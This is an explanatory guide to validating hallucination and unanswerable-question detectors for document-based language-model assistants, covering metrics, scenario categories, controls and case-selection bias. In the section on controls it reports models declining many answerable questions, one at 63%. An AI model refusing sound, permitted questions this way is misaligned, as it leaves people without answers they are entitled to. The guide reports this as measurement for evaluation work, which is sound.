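# How to validate an uncertainty or hallucination detector

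## What a detector does and what a validation must show

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It will answer almost any question, including ones it has no means of answering, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is false or its source does not support it, but the model presents it as sound. The details of the definition vary between studies.

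An uncertainty or hallucination detector is a program that scores how untrustworthy each question or answer is and flags those with high enough scores. Depending on the system around it, a flag may block the answer, start another search for information, or send the case to a human reviewer.

Validating a detector means measuring how often it is right on the kind of cases it will be used on. The procedure is to run the detector on some cases, mark each verdict right or wrong, and count. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the cases and deciding the right verdict for each one.

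### What goes in and what comes out

Many detectors monitor assistants that answer questions from a collection of documents. Such an assistant searches the collection for passages that resemble the question, then gives the question and those passages, called the context, to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors through one interface, defines a detector by its inputs and outputs. A detector of hallucinated answers receives the context, the question and the answer. A detector of unanswerable questions receives only the context and the question, so it can run before an answer exists. Both return a score between 0 and 1, a label and, optionally, evidence such as the stretch of text that looks unsupported.

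Commercial detectors have similar inputs and outputs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one that takes a source text, a question and a response, and scores the response for grounding and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a source that names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and a user who asks for Japan's. The response that Japan's capital is London gets a low grounding score. The response that the UK's capital is London is true and supported by the source, but it gets a low relevance score. AWS runs the check only on outputs because it needs a response. The checker in OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* takes an answer, searches a firm's documents for support, and returns a flag and a confidence score.

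These two products score in opposite directions. A high AWS score means a good response, and AWS blocks responses that score below the cut-off, whereas a high OpenAI confidence means a suspected hallucination. From here on, a high score means "less trustworthy".

### Where the score comes from

There are four main families of detector, and they differ in the signal they use.

The first uses token probabilities and treats probability spread over several possible next words as a sign of uncertainty. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, in which the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is about 0.90 here. If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy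 would be about 0.4.

Another family of detectors measures agreement between repeated answers. These detectors put the same question to the model several times, group the replies by meaning, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If four of five replies agree, the entropy over the groups is 0.50, and if all five agree, it is zero.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) average the activations over a batch of unanswerable questions and subtract the average over answerable ones to get a direction in activation space. They do this at many places in the model and keep the direction that most strongly pushes the model towards replying "unanswerable" when added to the activations.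 A new question's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

The last family uses a second model to check the text and give a verdict. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a checker built for a company whose documents accumulate over the years. When somebody uploads a new file, a language model compares each new passage with similar passages from older files and returns a verdict on whether they contradict each other, with a confidence and a reason.

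The choice of family matters for validation because each family misses different errors. Token probabilities and repeated answers both measure the model's uncertainty, so detectors based on them can miss errors the model makes confidently. If the model gives the same false answer five times, the entropy is zero and the detector does not flag the answer, a failure that Pesaranghader and Li stress. A test made up of questions on which the model is uncertain would overstate such a detector's performance. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also point out that methods which use internal states require hosting the model oneself, whereas comparing several answers requires only their text.

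### Bad inputs and bad outputs

The term "hallucination detector" covers two different jobs. One is to recognise a bad input, meaning a question that the documents do not answer or documents that contradict each other. The other is to recognise a wrong answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of when models should decline to answer, uses separate notation for the two, with *a*(*x*) for how far a query *x* can be answered at all and *c*(*x*, *y*) for the model's confidence in a particular output *y*. According to the survey, *a*(*x*) is hard to capture using *c*(*x*, *y*).

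Whether an input is bad mostly doesn't depend on the model that receives it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in it. Applying this definition requires the question and the passages, but no model or answer key. Whether an output is bad does depend on the model, because two models can receive the same question and passages and only one of them answer correctly.

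An input detector and an output detector can disagree even when neither makes an error. Suppose an assistant answers questions from a staff handbook, and an employee asks how much notice parental leave requires. The handbook states 30 days, clearly and once, but the assistant replies 60. The input detector should not flag the question, because the handbook answers it, but the output detector should flag the reply, because it is wrong. The employee then asks what the parking allowance is at the Lyon office, which the handbook never mentions, and the assistant replies that it cannot find this. Now the input detector should flag the question, but the output detector should not flag the reply, because declining was correct.

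This happens fairly often. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time gave wrong answers to a fair share of questions with sufficient context, and right answers 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of those right answers were to yes-or-no questions, where a guess has even odds, and in other cases the model knew the answer from its training. Zahweh and colleagues found something similar with conflicting documents. They uploaded revised documents that contradicted the originals, then asked 200 questions about the altered passages. In one configuration, the share of correct answers fell from 62.5% to 51.0%, but only 3.0% of answers contained the planted false value. The share of questions the assistant declined rose from 32.0% to 42.5%. An output detector that looks for false statements would have had no reason to flag most of the damage the conflicts caused.

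Some detectors fall between the two types. The method in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reads only the question, like an input detector, but it predicts whether a particular model will answer correctly, so a clear question can be a positive case for one model and not for another. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a detector of ambiguous questions that rewrites each question in several ways and looks for disagreement among the answers. It also flags many questions that people had labelled unambiguous, because the model's answers to them still change with the wording. Those flags are false alarms when scored against the human labels, but correct detections when scored against the model's behaviour. A validation therefore has to specify first whether it is testing the detection of a property of the question or the prediction of the model's behaviour.

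### A detector that got 19 of 20 right

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers staff questions from company documents. Its developers add a detector that reads the question and the retrieved passages and flags inputs the assistant should not answer directly. To test it, they write 20 scenarios by hand. In 5, the documents lack the fact needed to answer the question. In another 5, the documents conflict, as when an old travel policy and a new one set different hotel limits. The remaining 10 have neither problem.

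The detector should flag the first two groups, which are the positive cases, but not the sound scenarios, which are the control cases. It misses one conflict and makes no other mistake, and the company announces that the detector is "95% accurate".

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases (5 unanswerable, 5 conflicting) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Control cases (sound) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
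| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classified correctly, (9 + 10)/20 = 95%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positive cases that it flagged, 9/10 = 90%. Specificity is the share of control cases that it did not flag, 10/10 = 100%.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many cases the test writers chose to include that should be flagged and how many that shouldn't. This test has equal numbers of both, so its 95% accuracy is the average of 90% and 100%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 50% on the same test, with a sensitivity of zero. One that caught every missing fact but no conflicts would score 75%, despite failing to flag half the cases it should.

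The table also shows that the 95% refers to inputs. Nobody recorded whether the assistant's answers to the 20 scenarios were right or wrong, so the figure does not mean that the detector catches 95% of false answers, though the announcement does little to prevent that misreading.

Readers can often recover the table of counts from published figures in the same way. Joren and colleagues report that a language model sorted 115 human-labelled contexts into sufficient and insufficient with 93% accuracy, and that its recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) were both 93.5%. Only one table fits those figures, with the model right on 58 of 62 sufficient contexts and 49 of 53 insufficient ones. These figures count a *sufficient* context as the positive. Anyone using the same model as an alarm for missing information would have to count an insufficient context as the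 positive instead, which gives a sensitivity of 49/53, or 92%, and a specificity of 58/62, or 94%. Switching the positive class changes the figures little here, but only because the model made four mistakes of each kind.

### Thresholds and AUROC

The detector gives each case in the table a score and flags the case if the score is above a threshold. Changing the threshold can change the table, even though the detector is the same. Suppose three positive cases score 0.91, 0.74 and 0.38, and three controls score 0.55, 0.22 and 0.10.

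| Threshold | Cases flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.91, 0.74 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 5/6 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.74, 0.55 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/6 |
| 0.3 | 0.91, 0.74, 0.55, 0.38 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces sensitivity and never increases specificity. The top and bottom rows have the same accuracy, but the detector misses a bad case in one and flags a sound case in the other.

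To judge scores without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random control, with a tie counting as half. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines AUROC this way. With three positives and three controls, there are nine pairs to compare. The positives at 0.91 and 0.74 score higher than all three controls, and the one at 0.38 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

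Detectors can rank differently by AUROC at spotting hallucinated answers than at spotting unanswerable questions. Parchiev and colleagues tested the same detectors on both jobs, using a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of them unanswerable. Average token entropy scored 0.674 on hallucinated answers, ahead of the 0.636 scored by a small language model used as a checker without training for the task. On unanswerable questions, the checker scored 0.924 and entropy scored 0.520, barely better than chance.

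A working assistant still needs a threshold, and a good AUROC does not supply one. Lavi and colleagues set theirs on a separate batch of labelled examples, choosing the point closest to full sensitivity with no false alarms. The best threshold varied between datasets, even where the scores still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. A threshold can also have no effect. Zahweh and colleagues set theirs deliberately low, at 0.40, because a person would review every flag and a missed contradiction seemed worse than an unnecessary review. On their two sets of test sentences, every conflict verdict had a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed an outcome.

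### What "95%" leaves open

OpenAI reports an AUROC of 0.876 for the default version of its document checker, and states beside it that the figure comes from 300 crafted statements, half of them positive, checked against the financial filings of Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. Because OpenAI describes the test, readers can debate whether it is a good one.

The company with the document assistant published only the figure "95% accurate". It didn't report which kinds of bad input the test scenarios covered, who chose the scenarios, or whether that person had already watched the detector run. Readers also can't tell who decided that a given pair of documents conflicted, whether a second person would have agreed, or whether the test used 20 cases or 20,000. Half of the test scenarios were bad inputs, but the company didn't report the base rate, which is the share of bad inputs among the questions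 that staff actually ask.

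## Scenario categories: unanswerable inputs, conflicting inputs and sound controls

The company's 20 scenarios contain two kinds of bad input, missing facts and clashing documents. Employees will also send the assistant other kinds, such as asking how to book the office gym when the office has no gym, or asking "when is the deadline?" without saying which one. A detector could catch every missing fact and miss all of these, and the company's test would not reveal this. Test writers therefore need a list of the ways an input can go wrong, with cases for each. A scenario category is a group of cases that are problematic for the same reason.

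### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Research on when language models should decline to answer provides a good starting list. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for datasets on abstention and uncertainty, shortlisted 82, and checked whether declining was the right response to at least some of the questions in each. They kept 17 and added 3 of their own, for a total of 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. Each question is labelled for whether a model should abstain, meaning hold back from a direct answer. The same labels can test an input detector, which should flag the questions a model should decline.

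Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions to decline into six categories.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What audience score does the latest season of a current TV series have? |
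| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a necessary detail | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | The question leaves out what the user means | When did "we" last miss the national college tournament? |

The categories overlap, so test writers need rules for borderline cases. A workable rule for three of the categories is to ask what would make the question answerable. If one more sentence in the documents would be enough, the context is underspecified. If the user would have to add something, such as which team "we" refers to, the intent is underspecified. If neither would help, for example because nobody has chosen a host for 2050, the answer is unknown.

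A subjective question has no agreed answer either, and no future event will settle it, whereas the 2050 host will eventually be public knowledge. A stale question already has a known answer, but the model learned an older one.

False premises are hard to distinguish from missing facts when an assistant works from documents. Suppose a company's documents never mention a gym, and someone asks about booking it. The question has a false premise if the office has no gym, but the context is underspecified if the office has one and nobody wrote it down. A detector that reads only the question and the documents cannot tell these cases apart, so a fair test requires only that it flag both. The difference still matters for the assistant's reply, because "there is no gym" would be false in the second case. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that answer from documents, includes questions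 about pages newer than the models' training data. Without any documents to search, models denied the premise in 32.4% of their responses to these questions, even though the newer pages contained the answers.

Stale is the only category in which the label clearly depends on the model. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated question set, and marked a question as one to decline if its answer had changed. A model trained on text from 2025 may know the new answer, in which case declining is a mistake. A model may also correctly answer questions about pages newer than its training data. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data predates all the newer pages in *DeclineCraft*, scored 19.8% accuracy on the questions about them.

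The list is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges, and some examples seem to fit their categories poorly. For instance, a request to translate an audio file, sent to a text-only model, falls under "answer unknown", although anyone who can play the file and speaks the language knows what it means. A company whose staff send attachments might want a seventh category for requests beyond the assistant's abilities.

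### How much results vary between categories

A model's refusal to answer is a crude detector, so the AbstentionBench results give an idea of how much sensitivity can vary between categories. Of the questions it should have declined, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, declined 95% of the stale ones, 82% of those with underspecified intent, 79% of those with unknown answers, 73% of the subjective ones, 69% of those with underspecified context and 53% of those with false premises. A test limited to one category would therefore have put this model's sensitivity between 53% and 95%, depending on the category. The differences between categories are more informative than the exact percentages, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and the language model that judged whether each response was a refusal was right only 88% of the time.

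Results vary within a category too. Across the whole benchmark, models came close to perfect on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything about the patient. MediQ belongs to the underspecified context category, as does a set of school maths problems with everything before the final question removed. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 91% of those maths problems and 53% of graduate-level science questions cut in the same way. Format may be part of the reason, because the medical and science questions come with multiple-choice options, so a model can always pick one, while the maths problems have no options.

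Newer models still perform unevenly across the datasets. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six of them, and its recall ranged from 55.6% to 100%. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists two more models across three of the datasets, in *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk*, *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*.

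| Dataset and category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns (answer unknown) | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| FreshQA (stale) | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |
| UMWP, maths problems (underspecified context) | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The top row rests on very few questions. Every figure published for Known Unknowns fits a set of 23 unanswerable and 23 answerable questions, since 95.7% is 22 out of 23 and 82.6% is 19 out of 23. The figures for the other two datasets fit 100 questions each, the size of the benchmark's quick version, which anyone can run using Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*. The low scores on FreshQA may come partly from the labels. If the later run kept the 2024 labels, a model with newer training data would lose marks for giving the correct new answer.

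Better models do not reliably close these gaps, so a company that skips a category cannot count on the next model upgrade to cover it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on abstention, and that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they came from. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better with unanswerable questions.

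### Four kinds of conflict

Conflicting inputs differ in which things conflict. In the company's test, the conflict is between two documents, such as the old and new travel policies.

A document can also clash with what the model learned in training. Suppose an expenses guide from 2013 gives the standard French VAT rate as 19.6%, but the model has learned that it is 20%. The input is consistent, so a detector that only compares passages will miss the clash. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such clashes by having the model answer once without the documents and once with them, then comparing the two answers. On 100 test cases, this method had an accuracy of 81% and a recall of 77%. When the answers disagree, the system follows the documents. Many companies would want the same, since they supply documents so that the assistant doesn't rely on its memory. They would then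 have to decide whether the detector should flag this kind of conflict at all.

Instructions can also conflict, as when the company's standing instructions limit replies to 50 words and an employee asks for the full text of a policy. None of the three conflict benchmarks described below contains such cases, so a company that wants to test for them has to write its own.

Finally, a question can contradict itself. An employee writes, "I'm taking two weeks off, from Monday the 3rd to Friday the 7th. How many days do I book?" This is similar to a false premise, except that the conflict is within the question rather than with an outside fact, so a detector can notice it without any documents. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on maths problems that other researchers had spoiled in one of five ways: deleting key information,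 making it ambiguous, adding unrealistic conditions, bringing in unrelated objects or deleting the question itself. Adding unrealistic conditions comes close to self-contradiction, but the results cover all five ways together. The models' rates of correct abstention ranged from 17% to 54%. Yet for most of the models, a probe on the activations could tell spoiled problems from sound ones with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. A detector that reads activations might therefore do well on a category where the model itself often fails to abstain.

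### What counts as a conflict between documents

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as a set of documents in which at least one supports a given claim, fully or partially, and at least one contradicts it. Its benchmark, ConflictBench, combines five older datasets into 1,280 conflicting and 1,013 sound cases. Its detector uses a language model to label each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and flags the case if there is at least one supporting and one contradicting document. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the detector had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 97.7%.

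The detector's weaknesses differ between datasets. On a dataset of contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, it caught 93.5% of the conflicts but also flagged 13 of the 79 sound cases, a specificity of 83.5%. On ambiguous questions, it raised no false alarms but missed 46 of 291 conflicts. A company whose documents contain a lot of opinion, for instance in project reviews, should expect a higher false alarm rate than the overall figure.

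*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) builds conflicts from a database of facts. It takes a small network of linked facts, has a language model alter part of it, and turns the original and altered versions into two passages. In a single-hop conflict, one statement directly contradicts another, while in a multi-hop conflict the reader has to combine statements to find the contradiction. For example, one passage places the town of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. The other states that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. Five models identified between 37.9% and 83.6% of the conflicts. When they also had to point to every clashing statement, their scores fell to between 17.4% and 55.0%. Multi-hop conflicts were harder on both measures.

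*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) presents NatConfQA, a dataset that labels whether each pair of answers to a question conflicts. It draws on fact-checking datasets, in which some evidence supports a claim and some refutes it. Two passages conflict if one says greenhouse gases have caused 0.45°C of warming and the other says 0.8°C. Passages that name dogs, cats and ferrets as pets that can test positive for the virus behind COVID-19 give different answers that do not conflict. With an ordinary prompt, eight models reported between 37.8% and 67.8% of the conflicts. Telling them to look for conflicts raised every model's recall, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. Questions with a mixture of conflicting and compatible answers were the hardest. The extra instruction raised average recall on these only from 46.0% to 53.3%, compared with a rise from 54.5% to 71.3%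 on yes-or-no questions.

| Benchmark | What the label applies to | Conflicting cases | Sound cases | Conflicts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictBench | A claim and its documents | 1,280 | 1,013 | 90% |
| MAGIC | A pair of passages | 1,080 | 0 | 38–84% |
| NatConfQA | Each pair of answers | 269 | 408 | 38–68% |

The last column does not rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because the models and tasks differ. In ConflictBench, a program has to classify a claim it receives, while in NatConfQA, a model has to mention the conflict in its answer without being prompted. The company's detector receives a question and passages and returns a flag. This task is somewhere between the two, so neither figure predicts how well the detector will do.

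### Differences that are not conflicts

Two documents can give different figures without contradicting each other. If the company had 410 employees in 2023 and 455 in 2024, its annual reports for those years can both be right. Benchmarks do not always separate such differences from contradictions. ConflictBench includes a question about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, for which the passages may give numbers from different dates. Wang and colleagues use vitamin D guidelines from 2010 and 2020, which recommend different doses, as an example of contradictory documents. They also have a separate type, temporal conflict, for such cases. The two warming figures in NatConfQA could also both be correct if the passages covered different periods.

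Whether a detector should flag such a case depends on the question and on whether the documents are dated. "How many employees did we have in 2023?" has one answer. "How many employees do we have?" also has one if a reader can tell which report is newer. If neither report is dated, nobody can tell which figure is current, and the detector should flag the question.

The company's own test may have this problem, because its developers counted an old and a new travel policy with different hotel limits as a conflict. If the new policy states that it replaces the old one, the question has a correct answer and the scenario belongs among the controls.

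### Why a test needs controls

Controls are sound inputs that show whether a detector flags too much. A program that flags every input without reading it would make no mistakes on the company's other scenarios, but it would wrongly flag every control.

| Test set | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive cases only | 100% | 100% | undefined | 100% |
| 10 positive cases and 10 controls | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

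Without controls the useless program looks perfect. Precision is no protection, because every flag is correct when the test contains nothing but positive cases.

MAGIC has no sound controls. All 1,080 of its pairs contain a conflict, so a program that always replied "conflict" would beat all five models at identification. The lack of controls also makes the models' scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's o1 identified 68.1% of the conflicts and the smaller GPT-4o-mini identified 83.6%, but Lee and colleagues noticed that o1 often replied "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. o1 might have recovered some of those points on a test that included sound pairs, where "no conflict" is the correct answer.

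Current models differ widely in how often they decline sound questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science in two versions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place. ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra declined none of them. Astra also declined about 74% of the questions without a correct option, but that figure alone would overstate how well it detects them. Removing the correct option raised each model's rate of declining by at most 11.1 points, so most of the variation between models was in how readily they declined questions in general.

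Ordinary controls, such as a simple question that the handbook clearly answers, catch only the crudest over-flagging. Suppose a detector flags any question whose passages contain two different amounts of money. It would catch the clashing hotel limits and pass every ordinary control. In real use, it would also wrongly flag a question about the hotel limit in Lyon because the same page lists the limit for Paris. To expose such a detector, the test needs hard controls, which look flawed but have a proper answer. One kind pairs dated figures with a question that names the year. Another uses a true premise that sounds false, such as "Why does the office close on Wednesday afternoons?" when the office does close then. "When is the deadline?" is also a hard control if the documents contain only one deadline.

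Controls also show whether a change that improves results on one kind of input worsens them on another. In NatConfQA, the instruction to look for conflicts helped all eight models find more of them. But it slightly lowered the quality of answers to questions without any conflict, by up to 5.5 points among the four models that Nachshoni and colleagues tested on those questions.

### Matched pairs

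The most informative control is a near-copy of a positive case that differs only in the feature that makes the case positive. A detector has to respond to that feature to get both cases right. A simple way to make such a matched pair is to take an answerable input and delete one fact needed to answer it.

One example pairs the question "What is the hotel limit in Lyon?" with this passage: "The hotel limit in Lyon is €140 a night. Staff pay for their own breakfast. Claims must reach the finance team within 30 days."

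| Version of the passage | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| All three sentences | Do not flag |
| Hotel limit deleted | Flag |
| Claims deadline deleted | Do not flag |

The first two versions are the matched pair. The third checks whether the detector reacts to any shortened passage. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, a detector that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

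The deletion must remove the fact completely. If another retrieved passage gives €280 as the maximum for two nights in Lyon, a reader can still work out the limit, so the supposed positive case is really a hard control.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, turned this check into a calculation. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, 16 on average, and the solver works out the rules from them and translates new sentences. Their Question Damage Score for an example *j* is

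D_Q(*j*) = the number of questions that need at least one word found in example *j* and in no other example.

In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two questions need that word, so the third example scores 2, and deleting it makes both questions unanswerable while leaving the rest of the puzzle intact. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. In the other 7, every example scored zero, so deleting any one example still leaves all the necessary words, and these shortened puzzles are hard controls.

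Majmudar and Filatova deleted the highest-scoring example from each puzzle. They then showed three models the original puzzle, its answer key and the shortened version, and asked whether the original answers could still be worked out.

| Model | Damaged puzzles recognised (of 46) | Undamaged puzzles wrongly rejected (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 0 |
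| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 |

The best sensitivity was therefore 72%, on an easier task than a detector's, since a detector sees only the shortened version. When the same models were told to solve the puzzles, or reply "N/A" if the examples were insufficient, they rarely replied "N/A" because of a deletion. GPT-5.4 never did, Gemini did twice and Claude did 21 times. Of Claude's 21 replies, 11 followed the deletion of the most important example and 10 followed the deletion of a random one, which often removes nothing important, so they had little to do with whether the puzzle was still solvable. Without the random deletions, which play the same role as the deleted claims deadline in the hotel example, Claude would have appeared to be the only model that detected missing information.

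The score is approximate because it treats words as indivisible. If a solver can rebuild a missing word from parts that occur in other examples, a puzzle marked as damaged is still solvable. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had itself judged unsolvable as on the original. It may have seen the published puzzles during training, or inferred the missing word in some way the score does not capture. More generally, a model may still answer correctly after a fact is deleted from the documents, because the model can retain that fact. The label remains sound for an input detector, but an output detector needs a label for the model's actual answer.

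### A coverage grid for the company's test

Test writers can check their coverage with a grid that has one row per category and columns for obvious flaws, subtle flaws and hard controls. An obvious flaw is visible on the surface, as when no retrieved passage touches on the topic or two sentences give different limits for the same thing. A subtle flaw takes closer reading, as when the passage covers the topic but lacks the one fact needed, or a conflict appears only when the reader combines two statements. Hard controls are sound inputs that resemble the flawed ones in that category. Suppose the company's developers sort their scenarios this way and find that only one, a conflict, has a subtle flaw. Their 10 sound scenarios are all ordinary controls, which belong to no category and stay outside the grid.

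| Category | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Hard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | empty | empty | empty |
| False premise | empty | empty | empty |
| Stale | empty | empty | empty |
| Subjective | empty | empty | empty |
| Underspecified context (missing fact) | 5 | empty | empty |
| Underspecified intent | empty | empty | empty |
| Document against document | 4 | 1 | empty |
| Document against the model's knowledge | empty | empty | empty |
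| Instruction against instruction | empty | empty | empty |
| Contradiction inside the question | empty | empty | empty |

The scenarios fill 3 of the 30 cells. If the missed conflict was the subtle one, the detector got every obvious case right and failed the only subtle case. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to doubt that the 95% would hold on a harder test.

Some cells can stay empty. The company may decide that its assistant should always follow the documents, which puts conflicts between the documents and the model's knowledge out of scope, and staff may rarely ask a policy assistant for its opinions. The company does not know how its detector behaves in any other empty cell, and it should say so when it publishes a figure.

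The cell for subtle missing facts is the easiest to fill, because the 10 sound scenarios already contain the facts that answer their questions. Deleting the sentence that states the needed fact from each would give 10 new positive cases, with the original scenarios, already in the test, as their matched controls.

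## Where the test inputs come from: hand-written, generated and collected cases

Even with these additions, every case in the company's test would start from a situation the detector's developers thought of. This matters even if every label is right, because sensitivity is an average over whichever positive cases are in the test.

Suppose the detector catches 95% of obvious flaws and 40% of subtle ones. Nine of the company's 10 original positive scenarios have obvious flaws. The expected sensitivity on a test with that mix is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, about what the company measured. If half of the bad inputs that staff send have subtle flaws, the sensitivity in real use is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%, which is 22 points lower only because the mix of cases is different.

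### How hand-picking raises the score

A developer who writes conflicting documents by hand tends to choose an obvious conflict, such as one passage that sets the hotel limit at €140 a night and another that sets it at €180. Conflicts in a company's real files can be much less tidy. The policy might give a limit of €140, while an outdated onboarding guide includes a sample expense claim of €540 for three nights. The developer also writes the question with the documents open, so it uses their wording and asks about "the hotel limit", whereas an employee might type "how much can i spend on a room in lyon".

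Developers also discard cases. Suppose they first wrote 26 scenarios and dropped 6 because the right verdict was hard to settle. In one of the six, the policy gives a hotel limit for "major cities" without listing them, and the question is about Lyon. If the detector got 19 of the remaining 20 right and would have got 3 of the dropped 6 right, its accuracy is 95% on the 20 but 85% (22/26) on the full set. Employees will still ask about Lyon, and the detector will have to either flag the question or leave it alone, so a disputed answer doesn't make a scenario faulty.

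Tuning a detector on its test scenarios can also inflate its score. Suppose the detector got 15 of the 20 scenarios right on its first run. The developers then read the five failures, added a sentence to the detector's prompt for each, and reran the test until the score reached 19. The added sentences may have improved the detector in general, or they may only fit the scenarios that prompted them. The developers can't tell which by rerunning the same 20 scenarios, and the detector's accuracy on new questions could still be 75%.

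Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores also inflates accuracy. A detector that scored cases at random would average 50% accuracy on the company's test at any threshold fixed in advance, but 62% if the developers picked the best threshold after seeing its 20 scores. With 100 positive cases and 100 controls, that inflated average would be 54%. Picking the best of many detectors on one test set inflates the winner's score in much the same way.

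### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medicine has the most evidence on how much the choice of cases matters. Like a hallucination detector, a new blood test or scan flags some cases and not others, and researchers check its results against a more reliable examination. In the simplest design, called case-control, they recruit patients known to have the disease and, separately, healthy volunteers. In a cohort design, they instead enroll everyone who arrives with suspicious symptoms and then find out who has the disease.

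The case-control design tends to make a test look better than it is. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. The design leaves out people with mild disease and people whose symptoms have another cause. The error from testing only part of the range of patients is called spectrum bias. The company's test has the same design, with obviously flawed questions as the cases and ordinary sound questions as the controls.

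Lijmer and colleagues measured the effect in 1999, using 184 studies that contained 218 evaluations of medical tests. Their yardstick was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 4 × 4 = 16, and a useless test has a DOR of 1. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with separately recruited patients and controls reported DORs 3.0 times as high as studies that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the DOR would turn 80% sensitivity and specificity into about 87% each, an error of only about seven percentage points on each measure.

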